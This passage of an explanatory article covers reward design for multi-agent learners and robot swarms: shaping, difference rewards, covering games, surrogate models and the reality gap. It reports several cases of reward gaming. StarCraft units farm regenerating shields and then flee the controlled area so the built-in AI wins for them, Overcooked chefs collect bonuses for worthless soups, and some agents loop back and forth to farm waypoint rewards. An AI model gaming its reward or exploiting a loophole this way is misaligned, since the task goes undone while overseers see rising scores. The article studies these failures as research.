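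The proof assumes that each action has a certain outcome. If chance plays a part, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 4 and 10, and learned rewards of 0, 9 and 10, which keep the same order. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has an average true value of 5, so it is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. But its average learned reward is also 5, which is less than the middle outcome's 9. The proof also assumes that the other agents act without randomness, whereas the agents in the experiments drew their actions from learned probabilities. The theorem is therefore more a motivation for the method than a guarantee that it works.

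The experiments required 8, 16 or 32 agents to cross a grid without blocking one another. The agents earned a small reward for each waypoint they reached, but received it only every 20 steps. With 16 or 32 agents, the learned reward worked better than either no bonus or a potential-based bonus for distance. It had no advantage when the original reward arrived on every step.

Some groups got stuck stepping back and forth, which earned them the waypoint reward about half the time. A new reward that ranks behaviours in the same order as the old one also keeps any reward for going in circles. Steady travel would have earned more, but agents that explored too little did not discover this, and the reward network had data on too few other behaviours to score them properly. More exploration reduced the problem.

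### Damaging the same shields again

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a popular test of cooperation in which each unit in a small army from the game StarCraft II is a separate learner. Its designers added a bonus for damaging enemy units' health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the learners stopped finishing off Protoss units when they had the chance, and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again to collect more reward.

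Destroying an enemy with, say, 100 points of health and 50 of shields earns the team 150 points of bonus if the shields never recover, but 300 if the team first lets them recover from zero to full three times. The bonus is not potential-based, because it counts damage but not recovery. If the potential were the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields, each point of recovery would subtract what the team had earned for the damage, apart from discounting. Ma and colleagues mention a later potential-based reward for StarCraft II that depends on units' remaining health.

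Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit, but they don't describe the change. They say the units then learned to run out of the area where the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought the battle. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the challenge, recalls that rewards were rising and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at what the units were doing. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

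Foerster places this second exploit in the first experiments, before any shaping, which makes the order of events less clear than in Dharna and colleagues' account. It also means that the damage bonus did not cause the exploit. The agents were maximising the reward for winning, and the software let them win without learning to fight. Potential-based shaping can't prevent this, because it preserves the optimal behaviour in the simulator as programmed, even when that behaviour exploits a loophole.

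### Tuning bonuses against match results

Bonuses that are not potential-based can work well if the designer checks them against the true objective. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained players for simulated two-a-side football. Besides rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding, each player received one bonus for its speed towards the ball and another for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Running away from the ball carried no penalty, so a player could in principle collect bonuses by running back and forth.

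Thirty-two players trained at once, each with its own weights for the different rewards. When a player's expected win rate against another player fell below 47%, it could copy that player's network and reward weights, with some random changes. The bonuses therefore guided learning within matches, while wins and losses determined which reward weights were kept.

Players with bonuses soon began to beat an opponent that moved at random. They started by rushing at the ball, but the relative weight of the bonus for doing so fell quickly, and they learned to spread out and pass, although no bonus directly rewarded passing. To test for cooperation, the researchers gave a player the ball with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side, and ran 100 trials for each side. With the teammate on one side, successful passes rose from 0 for an early version of the player to 76 for a late version,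 and interceptions fell from 100 to 24. With the teammate on the other side, successful passes rose from 31 to 56, and interceptions fell from 90 to 27.

This approach needs a true score that is quick to measure. A match lasted at most 45 seconds, and the late version had trained for 80 billion steps. A swarm whose true score takes months to measure could not tune its bonuses this way. Winning also depends on the opponents. Of three reference teams, A usually won or drew against B, B against C, and C against A, so bonus weights that succeed in one population may not be the best against another.

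### Measuring what a bonus encourages

Urgun and Gungor looked for faulty incentives more directly, in the cooking game Overcooked. In one layout, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. The game's built-in bonuses are 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, and each goes to the chef who performs the action. But the simulator lets chefs start cooking too early, and it awards the 5 points even for a soup that nobody ordered. Chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None earned the delivery reward, and 386 contained only one onion.

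To find such faults, Urgun and Gungor wrote a diagnostic program before the search for a better reward began. It replays a recorded situation twice, once with a chef acting and once with both chefs waiting, and compares the rewards. If a useless action earns more than waiting, the reward encourages it. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to rewrite the bonus as code. It produced two candidates in each of two rounds and could test changes in short training runs. The choice of which candidate to keep depended only on the true task return.

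| Version of the bonus | Gap for cooking a wrong recipe | Gap for picking up a worthless soup | True return in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for both errors | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Pickup gap corrected, supplier also credited | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

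Penalties alone removed the bad incentives, but the chefs still delivered nothing of value. They began to cook proper soups only when both received credit for useful ingredients. The best version of the reward also credited the supplier when its partner collected a valid soup.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new chefs five times with each type of reward. The repaired reward reached an average return of 87.2. The built-in bonuses, divided equally between the chefs, reached 65.6, and a reward written by a language model that saw only training statistics reached 65.1. A reward written by a language model with the same tools but no diagnostic measurements reached 37.3, and the delivery reward alone reached zero. The repaired reward's lead over the shared built-in bonuses is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, the repaired reward reached 168.0 and the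 one based on training statistics reached 163.1. In a second kitchen, the model without measurements found the recipe problem, and its reward reached 372.1, close to the repaired reward's 380.4.

There is therefore good evidence that measuring incentives can expose a fault, but weaker evidence that it leads to a better final reward. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, and they had to write a separate diagnostic for each task. The program can check only the events that its designers thought of, and the repaired reward has no guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

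Their clearest result is that the team's return depended on who received the bonus. In the repaired reward, the cook received 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 when the cook put an ingredient in the pot. The researchers then gave all 6 points to the cook, which left the team's total bonus per placement unchanged. The average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because the supplier stopped passing ingredients. The built-in bonuses showed the same pattern, with a return of 65.6 when the chefs shared them and 0.4 when only the acting chef received them. This can happen only if each agent learns from its own reward, because a learner that trains on one reward for the whole team receives the same signal however the designer divides the points.

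## Individual rewards that work against the group's goal

A group can reach a poor result even if every measurement is correct. This can happen when units learn from separate rewards, as the chefs in Overcooked did, and each one keeps the reward it earns, which is the obvious choice.

Suppose ten robots choose between two sites. Site A pays 10 − x to each robot there, where x is the number of robots at A, because they get in each other's way. Site B pays 1.5 to each robot, however many use it. The true objective is the total:

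G = x(10 − x) + 1.5(10 − x).

If seven robots are at A, an eighth would earn 2 there, which is more than it gets at B, so it moves. A ninth would earn only 1, so it stays at B. The only Nash equilibrium therefore has eight robots at A, for a total of 19. The best split has four at A, for a total of 33.

A robot that joins A reduces the reward of every robot already there by 1 point, but its own reward doesn't include that loss. The ten rewards still add up to G in every split, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. Neither a potential-based bonus nor a rule that spreads robots until both sites give about the same reward would change the equilibrium. The foragers that matched food patches spread out in this way without measuring any reward.

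### Factored and learnable rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which individual rewards lead a large group of independent learners to a high G. They argue that such a reward should be factored and learnable. A reward is factored if, when the other learners keep their actions fixed, a change in one learner's action raises its reward exactly when it raises G. A reward is learnable if it depends strongly on the learner's own action and only weakly on what the others do. They measure learnability as the typical change in a learner's reward when it changes its action, divided by the typical change when the others change theirs.

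A robot's own earnings are not a factored reward. When a fifth robot moves from B to A, its earnings rise from 1.5 to 5, but G falls from 33 to 32.5.

Rewarding every robot with G is factored by definition, and in a group of ten it is also fairly learnable. Suppose nine robots are still choosing at random while the tenth is learning which site is better. On average, G is 1.5 points lower if the tenth robot goes to A, but the other robots' choices typically move G by 3 to 5 points. The tenth robot has to try each site about 60 times before the difference is two standard errors from zero.

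Now suppose a hundred such groups work in separate places, and all 1,000 robots receive the grand total as their reward. The robot's choice still changes the total by 1.5 points, but the total now varies randomly by about 41 points. The robot needs around 6,000 trials of each site to tell which is better, and the other robots will have changed their behaviour long before it finishes.

A reward that depended only on the robot's own choice would have no such noise, but it could not be factored. Going to A raises G if three or fewer other robots are there and lowers it if four or more are, so no fixed reward for each site can be right in both cases. Wolpert and Tumer show with a similar example that a reward cannot in general be both perfectly factored and completely free of this noise.

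### Subtracting what the unit did not affect

A difference reward keeps G but subtracts the part that a unit had no influence on. Unit i receives

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with unit i absent or doing a default action).

Dᵢ is always factored. If unit i changes its action and the others do not, the second term stays the same, because it does not depend on unit i's actual action. Dᵢ therefore changes by exactly as much as G.

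Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In the example, the reward for a robot at A is

x(10 − x) − (x − 1)(11 − x) = 11 − 2x,

which equals its own earnings, 10 − x, minus the x − 1 points that it costs the others. A robot at B gets 1.5, as before.

| Robots at A | Earnings of each robot at A | Difference reward at A | G |
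|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 33 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 2 | −5 | 19 |
| 9 | 1 | −7 | 10.5 |

The fourth robot at A receives 3, so it stays. A fifth would receive 1 at A, which is less than the 1.5 it receives at B, so it stays at B and the group settles at the best split.

The subtraction also removes most of the noise, because whatever happens in the other 99 groups appears in both terms and cancels out. A robot therefore needs about 16 trials of each site whether there is one group or a hundred.

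The "aristocrat" utility is G minus its average over all the actions the unit could have taken, given what the others did. It is factored for the same reason. If k other robots are at A and both sites have equal weight in the average, a robot receives 3.75 − k for choosing A and k − 3.75 for choosing B. A positive reward means it made the better choice, and eight trials of each site are now enough. Tumer and Wolpert report in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, under mild approximations, this is the most learnable reward of its kind. The average can be hard to compute, so designers often use a fixed default action instead.

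A factored reward guarantees only that, at an equilibrium, no unit can raise G by acting alone. Under a difference reward, the two robots that met at the worse site to lift an object would stay there, because G would drop from 4 to 0 if either left.

### Seven nights at a crowded bar

Wolpert and Tumer tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people choose when to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor full. Each week, 168 agents pick one of seven nights. A night with y guests is worth y·e^(−y/6), which is highest at six guests, and G is the sum over the seven nights. If the agents spread out evenly, 24 per night, G is about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, which raises G to about 13.2.

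All agents used the same simple learning rule, and Wolpert and Tumer averaged results over 50 runs for each reward. When the guests split a night's value equally, G got worse as the agents learned. Each agent's share is e^(−y/6), which is largest on the emptiest night, so agents seeking a larger share push attendance towards 24 on every night. When every agent received G as its reward, the agents reached the best outcome but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the wonderful life reward.

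In a second version, only one night counted towards G. Under the equal split, every agent then had an incentive to attend that night, which made the night almost worthless. Agents given the shared reward took 1,250 weeks to reach the best outcome, five times as long as those given the wonderful life reward. The wonderful life reward also took less computation, because an agent needed to know only how many others came on its own night, whereas G required the attendance on all seven.

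The advantage also appears in search problems. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, gave each of 20 items its own learner, which chose a bin for it, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. With the wonderful life reward, the learners used 3.3 bins on average, and 72% of runs ended within one bin of the best result. With a shared reward they used 7.8 bins, and no run came that close. (Both rewards used a smoothed version of G that favours full or empty bins, so the learners were already following a proxy.)

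Tumer and Wolpert had learners decide which of up to 1,000 faulty measuring devices to combine so that their errors cancelled out. Learners that received G as a shared reward did worse than a simple search, while those with the aristocrat reward did better than the search, by up to a factor of 20 in the largest group.

The choice of default action can also affect performance, even though the reward is factored under any default. In a model of people choosing music formats, Wolpert and colleagues tested rewards that used either no format or every format as the default. Using every format outperformed using none by a factor of more than 100.

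### When the comparison leaves someone out

The proof that a difference reward is factored requires the subtracted term not to depend on the unit's action. That condition fails if other units react to the action and the designer doesn't allow for it. Wolpert and Tumer built such a case by making two followers attend on whichever night their leader picked.

Suppose G is 1 if all three go on Tuesday and 0 if all three go on Monday. To calculate the leader's reward, the designer resets the leader to Monday but forgets to reset the followers. After a Tuesday visit, the subtracted term is then the value of G for a leader on Monday and followers on Tuesday. This combination can never happen, but the formula for G still gives it a value, say 3. The leader receives 1 − 3 = −2 for choosing Tuesday and 0 for choosing Monday, so it learns to choose Monday. If the designer resets all three, the leader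 receives 1 − 0 = 1 for Tuesday and learns to choose Tuesday.

Wolpert and Tumer ran simulations with values of G chosen to make this mistake as harmful as possible. Performance started poor and got worse. After 500 weeks, a program identified agents whose attendance was strongly correlated and began resetting them together, and performance jumped to the best possible level. A designer can therefore estimate from data which units influence one another, but the correlations were easy to find in this experiment because the followers copied their leader exactly.

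### Foraging robots and the cost of collisions

Real robots can rarely calculate G without themselves in it. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, use a substitute based on time. Their simulated robots collect items and learn which way to turn when another robot comes within 4 cm. A robot can measure C, the time it spends resolving a collision, and P, the productive time that follows before the next one. The self-interested reward is P − C. The difference reward is

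βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)·C̄,

where n is the number of robots, α and β are the rates at which a robot loses by colliding and gains by foraging, and C̄ stands for the collision time of the others, which each robot has to estimate. The last term plays the same part as the x − 1 points in the ten-robot example. With 36 robots and both rates set to 1, every second of C̄ costs 70 points.

Shtossel and Kaminka compared two types of learner in swarms of 4 to 36 robots in three arenas. Each swarm learned for 12 simulated hours and then foraged for 20 minutes. The researchers repeated every test with 20 random seeds. One type, called an R-learner, stored values for all 256 combinations of readings from eight sensors. The other type was modular and gave each sensor its own small learner, which voted for a direction. The robot then picked a direction with probability proportional to its votes.

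When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced the difference reward with the self-interested one, the R-learner collected far fewer items, while the modular learner did about as well as before. They have no explanation for this robustness.

One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the reward has little influence on the modular robots. A module whose sensor detects no neighbour always votes for its own direction, and only modules that do detect one use what they have learned. When only one sensor detects a neighbour, seven of the eight votes are therefore fixed. This limits both the harm a bad reward can do and the benefit of a good one. Consistent with this, when both learners used the difference reward in the first arena, the R-learner outperformed the modular learner only in the most crowded tests.

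The experiment shows that the choice of individual reward can determine whether a learner succeeds in a realistic foraging task, but not that modular learning solves the alignment problem.

### Robots that grade themselves

In some swarms, robots keep learning after deployment by copying one another. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2024), in *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots*, review systems in which robots send their controller settings to their neighbours, sometimes with a score that each robot calculates from its own observations. Settings with high scores spread through the swarm, so the score plays the same role as the payoff in the replicator equation. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch between the score and the group's goal can lead the whole swarm to a Nash equilibrium that is not the best outcome for the group.

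The ten robots would do even worse by copying each other than by reasoning about their own interest. With eight at A, those at A earn 2 each and those at B earn 1.5, so a robot at B copies the others and moves to A. The nine robots now at A earn only 1 each, so one of them copies the robot at B and moves there. The swarm's total alternates between 19 and 10.5 and averages close to 15, which is what the robots would earn if site A did not exist. If they scored themselves by the difference reward instead, the number at A would alternate between four and five, for totals of 33 and 32.5.

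That score is hard to compute. Cazenille and colleagues point out that calculating each robot's exact contribution can require comparing every possible subset of the swarm, and 30 robots have more than a billion subsets. A difference reward needs only one comparison per robot, but it still requires knowing what the swarm would have achieved without that robot.

Evolved swarms avoid the problem if all robots share one controller and a program scores it by the performance of the whole swarm. If each of the ten robots independently goes to A with probability 0.42, the total averages 30.6, which is close to the best possible. However, a swarm that learns on its own in the field has no program to score the whole group. Copying between robots can also partly correct the problem. Robots that have exchanged settings resemble one another, so a setting that lowers one robot's own reward but helps nearby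 robots with the same setting can still spread.

Local learning works well when a robot's success usually adds to the swarm's. In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots*, Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues (2021) had 64 small robots learn from one another how to gather in a lit part of an arena. The robots succeeded when their bodies allowed them to slide or push past each other. The lit area was too small for all of them, but a robot that reached it raised the swarm's score unless it kept another one out.

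### Paying for duplicated work

In the ten-robot example, a difference reward leads to the best split because there is only one equilibrium. Many tasks have several equilibria, and in those tasks a reward that is deliberately not factored can give a better guarantee.

The evidence comes from covering games, in which units choose places to cover and G counts the value of each covered place once, however many units cover it. Suppose two drones are watching a wildfire, and one can watch the ridge (worth 10) or the road (9), while the other can watch the ridge or the creek (1). The best total is 19, with the first drone at the road and the second at the ridge. If they start at the ridge and the creek, the total is 11, and a difference reward keeps them there. The first drone's reward would fall from 10 to 9 if it moved to the road, and the second's would fall from 1 to 0 if it joined the first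 at the ridge, because a second observer adds nothing. Rewarding both drones with G would not help, since either move alone lowers G.

In *Covering Games*, Gairing (2009) proposed giving units some reward for duplicated work. For places that up to ten units can share, his rule gives a unit the full value if it is alone, 41.8% if two are there, 25.4% if there are three, and progressively less down to 6.5% for ten. The second drone now receives 4.18 for joining the ridge, so it leaves the creek, even though G falls from 11 to 10. The first drone's reward drops to 4.18, so it moves to the road for 9, which raises G to 19. The group escaped the poor equilibrium because the rule rewarded a move that temporarily lowered G.

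Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, give an exact formula for the guarantee. Let f(j) be the fraction of a place's value that each unit receives when j units share it, and suppose that at most k units can do so. The worst equilibrium in any such game achieves at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best possible G, where χ is the largest of the numbers

j·f(j) − f(j + 1), for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k − 1)·f(k).

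The difference reward has f(1) = 1 and zero after that, so χ is 1 and the guarantee is one half. Gairing's rule makes all these numbers equal, at about 0.58 for k = 10, which raises the guarantee to about 63%. For very large groups the guarantee is 1 − 1/e, also about 63%. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more when all units have the same options.

### What the better guarantee costs

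Rewarding duplicated work can also draw units away from the best arrangement. Suppose one drone can watch only the ridge, worth 10, and the other can watch either the ridge or a camp worth 4. The best total is 14, with one drone at each site, and a difference reward keeps them there. Under Gairing's rule, the second drone gets 4.18 at the ridge and 4 at the camp, so it joins the first. The total falls to 10, and this is the only equilibrium.

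Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable if each unit knows only which places it can choose and how many other units are at each one. A rule that guarantees more than half of the optimum's value at the worst equilibrium cannot also guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. The table shows the values from their formulas for large groups.

| Reward rule | Guarantee at the worst equilibrium | Guarantee at the best equilibrium |
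|---|---|---|
| Equal split of each place's value | 50% | 50% |
| Difference reward | 50% | 100% |
| Rule designed for a 60% guarantee | 60% | 75% |
| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |
| Switching rule with extra information | 63% | 100% |

The method in the last row avoids the trade-off by giving units more information. Each unit compares the most valuable uncovered place it could take with the most valuable one available to a wider set of units linked to it through their options. If its own is at least as valuable, it uses the difference reward. Otherwise, it uses Gairing's rule. Units must communicate to find out what remains uncovered elsewhere.

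These percentages are for the worst possible games. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, simulated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles, each with an 80% chance of success, chose among 11 targets, and found the worst equilibrium of each problem. The lowest result was 71.5% of the optimum with the difference reward, 74.4% with an equal split and 80.2% with a rule optimised for the worst case. The optimised rule also produced fewer poor results overall. The test did not measure the best equilibria, where the drawback of such a rule appears.

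*Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) describes a trade-off between a group's performance after every unit has chosen once and the performance it is guaranteed after settling down. A swarm with time for only one round of decisions may therefore need a different rule from one that has time to settle.

The advantage of departing from the difference reward also depends on what units can observe. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) found numerically that the difference reward gives the best possible guarantee in covering games where some units cannot see the others' choices. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) proves the same for a wide variety of networks in which units see only some of the others, as in many robot swarms.

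The ranking of rewards changes again when units are worth more together than apart. Paccagnan and Marden show that an equal split then gives the best guarantee, though it can be weak. If the value of a site grows with the square of the number of robots there, a group of ten is guaranteed only 10% of the optimum with an equal split, and about 5% with a difference reward.

Which reward works better also depends on how the group learns. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some learning rules lead a group to its best equilibrium instead of an arbitrary one. In a covering game, a group that learns this way would reach the optimum with a difference reward, so Gairing's rule could not improve the result and might worsen it. For simple learners that stop at the first equilibrium they find, Gairing's rule protects better against a poor one, provided they can see how many others have made the same choice.

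## Optimising against an approximate model or a simulator

Difference rewards require many calculations of G, and for some problems a single calculation takes hours. In those cases, designers have the group search with a faster evaluator, either a surrogate fitted to past evaluations or a simulator of the real task. Such an evaluator may be accurate for typical candidates and still mislead the search, because the search favours candidates that the evaluator overrates.

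### False optima

*A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) gives the example of a simulation of airflow around a three-dimensional structure that could take more than ten hours. At that rate, a search that needs 10,000 evaluations would run for over 11 years. Designers therefore evaluate a sample of candidates, fit a model to the results and run the population's search against the model.

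The approximate model is often a quadratic formula, fitted by minimising its squared errors on the sample. With n variables it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients and needs at least that many samples: 66 for 10 variables and 18,336 for 190. Alternatives include neural networks and kriging, a method of interpolating between samples. With many variables, though, any model's predictions for most of the search space are guesses.

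A false optimum is a peak of the model that is not a peak of the true function. Jin warns that a population guided by the model alone is very likely to converge on one. Suppose an engineer tries green lights of 10, 20 and 30 seconds at a junction, and 10, 16 and 20 cars a minute get through. The quadratic through these points is

10 + 0.6(x − 10) − 0.01(x − 10)(x − 20),

which peaks at 45 seconds with a prediction of 22.25 cars. In reality, a green light that long makes queues on the side street block the junction, and only 8 cars a minute get through. A swarm that searches on the model gathers at 45 seconds anyway. The particles' agreement is no evidence that they are right, since they all use the same formula. Averaging repeated scores doesn't help either, because the model returns the same error every time.

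The usual remedy is to keep checking some candidates with the true function:

1. Evaluate a starting set of candidates with the true function and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Let the population produce new candidates and score them with the surrogate.
3. Evaluate a few of the highest-scoring candidates with the true function.
4. Add these results to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

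In the example, one true evaluation at 45 seconds is enough. A cubic curve through all four points peaks at 31 seconds, with a prediction of 20 cars. Checking the points with the highest predicted scores corrects overestimates, but the search may never check a good region that the model underrates. Jin describes a remedy that adjusts predictions to favour unexplored regions. The survey also recommends checking more often when the model is less accurate, since a fixed schedule can make the search swing back and forth.

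### Traffic lights in Málaga

Harada, Alba and Luque (2025), in *Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms*, tested this procedure on traffic lights in Málaga. A plan sets the length of 190 light phases, and its score depends mainly on travel time, waiting time and how many of 1,200 vehicles reach their destination. The true function was the traffic simulator SUMO, which took 3.5 seconds to score a plan, about 68 times as long as a neural network. A swarm of 100 particles searched for 300 rounds, with or without a surrogate. In the versions where the surrogate was retrained, SUMO scored the ten plans that the surrogate rated best in each round.

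| Training of the surrogate | Plans scored by SUMO | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 30,000 | 19.7 hours | Steady improvement |
| Once, on 100 plans | About 100 | 0.5 hours | No improvement on the starting plans |
| Once, on 8,200 plans | About 8,200 | 6.0 hours | Hardly any improvement after the switch to the surrogate |
| On 100 plans, then every round | About 3,000 | 3.9 hours | Final plans comparable to those found without a surrogate |
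| On 8,200 plans, then every round | About 10,400 | 11.7 hours | Final plans comparable to those found without a surrogate |

Harada and colleagues later compared the surrogates' predictions with true scores. The surrogates trained only once made large errors, which grew as the swarm moved further from the training plans. Retraining kept the average error at 3–7%, but it clearly improved the final plans only when the surrogate started with little data. The two searches that began with 8,200 true evaluations ended with similar scores.

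The retrained surrogates still explained almost none of the variation in the later plans' scores, probably because the plans were all about equally good by then. Apparently, the surrogates only had to keep the swarm away from bad regions.

### How accurate a surrogate has to be

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, set the surrogate's accuracy directly. Their artificial surrogate used the true function to compare two candidates, then reversed the result with a chosen probability. They gave three strategies 2,000 true evaluations on each of six test functions.

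The strategy that relied least on the surrogate used it only to choose which new candidates to evaluate on the true objective, and kept a candidate only if its true score beat its parent's. Even with a surrogate that was right half the time, no better than chance, this strategy did about as well as using no surrogate. A middle strategy evaluated the better-ranked half of the candidates on the true objective in every generation. The strategy that relied most on the surrogate ran on it for 30 generations before evaluating any candidate on the true objective. It was usually the worst of the three at 50% accuracy, but from about 57% it generally did as well as or better than the middle strategy.

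That threshold is probably too low for real surrogates. Hanawa and colleagues spread the errors evenly over the search space, but a fitted model is least accurate far from its data, where an unchecked search tends to go. In *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2026) measured accuracy on random traffic plans. For Málaga, a surrogate trained on 1,000 plans ranked about 63% of pairs of plans correctly, and one trained on a million plans ranked about 90% correctly.

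They then ran particle swarms using only such surrogates, for Málaga, Stockholm and Paris. More training data gave better final plans, but these remained slightly worse than plans found by searching with SUMO. A few results scored in the tens or hundreds, far worse than random plans, which average about 1.15 (lower is better).

Simulating a million plans one after another at 3.5 seconds each would take 41 days, compared with 20 hours for a search without a surrogate. That much training is worthwhile only if many searches can reuse the model. *Green Optimization* (2026), by the same researchers, reports energy savings of up to 98% from surrogates in particle swarms and genetic algorithms, but also cases where surrogates made the results worse.

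Sometimes new evaluations are impossible, for example because experiments are dangerous. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) describes false optima as the main difficulty here. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) adds that existing data may contain few examples from the best region, so a search for high scores easily leaves the area where the model is reliable.

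A designer can then subtract a margin for uncertainty from each prediction. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to maximise such a cautious estimate. In the junction example, suppose the margin is 0 at 30 seconds, which the engineer has tested, and 4 at 45 seconds. The adjusted predictions are 20 and 18.25, so the search stays at 30 seconds. Jin's survey describes the opposite adjustment, which favours unexplored regions and is safer when true evaluations can correct the errors.

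### When more optimisation makes real robots worse

SUMO's scores served as the ground truth in the Málaga work, but they are only predictions about real traffic. Designers of robot swarms have compared simulator predictions with reality. Evolving a controller takes too many trials to run on physical robots, so designers score controllers in a simulator and load the best one onto the robots. Roboticists call the difference between the simulator and the physical world the reality gap.

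Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) were the first to show that further optimisation in a simulator can make a real swarm perform worse. They used 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7 cm across, in a 12-sided arena of 4.91 square metres with two black circles on the floor. The swarm had 240 seconds to gather on either circle. Its score was the fraction of robots on the more crowded circle, so 12 on one and 8 on the other would score 0.6.

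All the robots in a swarm ran the same neural network, with 24 inputs from the sensors, two outputs for the wheels and 50 adjustable parameters. In each iteration, an evolutionary algorithm tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20 and made 80 new ones by randomly changing those 20. The researchers ran the algorithm 30 times for 256 iterations and saved the best network from each run at iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested each of the 120 saved networks once in simulation and once on the real robots. An overhead tracking system calculated the scores and guided the robots to random starting positions, which limited human influence on the results.

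Between iterations 64 and 256, average performance rose in simulation and fell on the real robots, and both changes were statistically significant at the 95% level. Birattari and colleagues called this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. Theory predicts that optimising an imperfect proxy harder will first improve true performance and then reduce it, and this is an example on physical robots.

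The experiment covered one design method and one task, and the researchers regarded it as preliminary. They sampled only four stages, so the experiment can't show exactly when real performance peaked.

### Nine ways to evolve a controller

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more advanced evolutionary algorithms would cope better. It compared nine set-ups, from the simple algorithm of the 2016 experiment to ones that also evolve the network's structure. The five missions included foraging, gathering in a shelter and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each set-up produced ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulation runs for each.

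In simulation, all nine set-ups clearly outperformed a random walk. On 20 real e-pucks, the set-ups were at most marginally better than the random walk, and the differences between them disappeared. The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and on the real robots. The simulator was therefore reasonably accurate for the random walk, which nobody had optimised in it, but inaccurate for the behaviours that evolution had selected.

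Simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, but real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. The real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, which probably disrupted the orderly circular movements that worked in simulation. These problems arose even though every method included the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting conditions.

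### Why ready-made modules helped

Hasselmann and colleagues also tested a method called Chocolate, which lost much less performance on the real robots and did significantly better there than all nine evolutionary set-ups. Chocolate combines six behaviours, such as moving towards light or away from neighbours, with six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black floor. People wrote these modules once, without a particular mission in mind. Chocolate chooses which to use, links them together and adjusts their settings.

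A neural network can map sensor readings to wheel speeds in many ways, so evolution can find movements that work only because simulated robots slide along walls. Chocolate has far fewer ways to exploit such errors. In the earlier model M = G + ξ, limiting the options makes the simulator's error vary less between candidates, so a high score is more likely to reflect real quality.

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to this restriction, but Chocolate also uses a different search algorithm. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) provides some evidence that the algorithm was not decisive. Vanilla, an earlier version of Chocolate with a weaker search algorithm, also beat an evolutionary method in aggregation and foraging on 20 real e-pucks.

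Restricting the controller also rules out any behaviour that its modules don't allow. In simulation, some evolved networks did better than Chocolate. Evolved controllers can also work in reality. Francesca and Birattari describe ten aquatic robots whose evolved controllers worked well in a 330 by 190 metre stretch of water in Lisbon. The designers had divided the mission into four simpler tasks and evolved a controller for each.

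### Testing in a second simulator

A designer can check whether a controller depends on details of one simulator by testing it in another. *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (Ligot and Birattari, 2019) uses the term "pseudo-reality" for a simulation model used only for testing. A pseudo-reality can be the original simulator with different noise settings for the sensors and wheels, as in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* (2020).

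Ligot and Birattari found that a controller's performance can drop when it is moved from the simulation model it was designed in to a second model that is no more complex. They tested controllers this way and then swapped the two models' roles. For performance to drop, it is enough that the models differ and that the controller relies on features of the one it was designed in. Many researchers had attributed the reality gap to reality being more complex than simulation.

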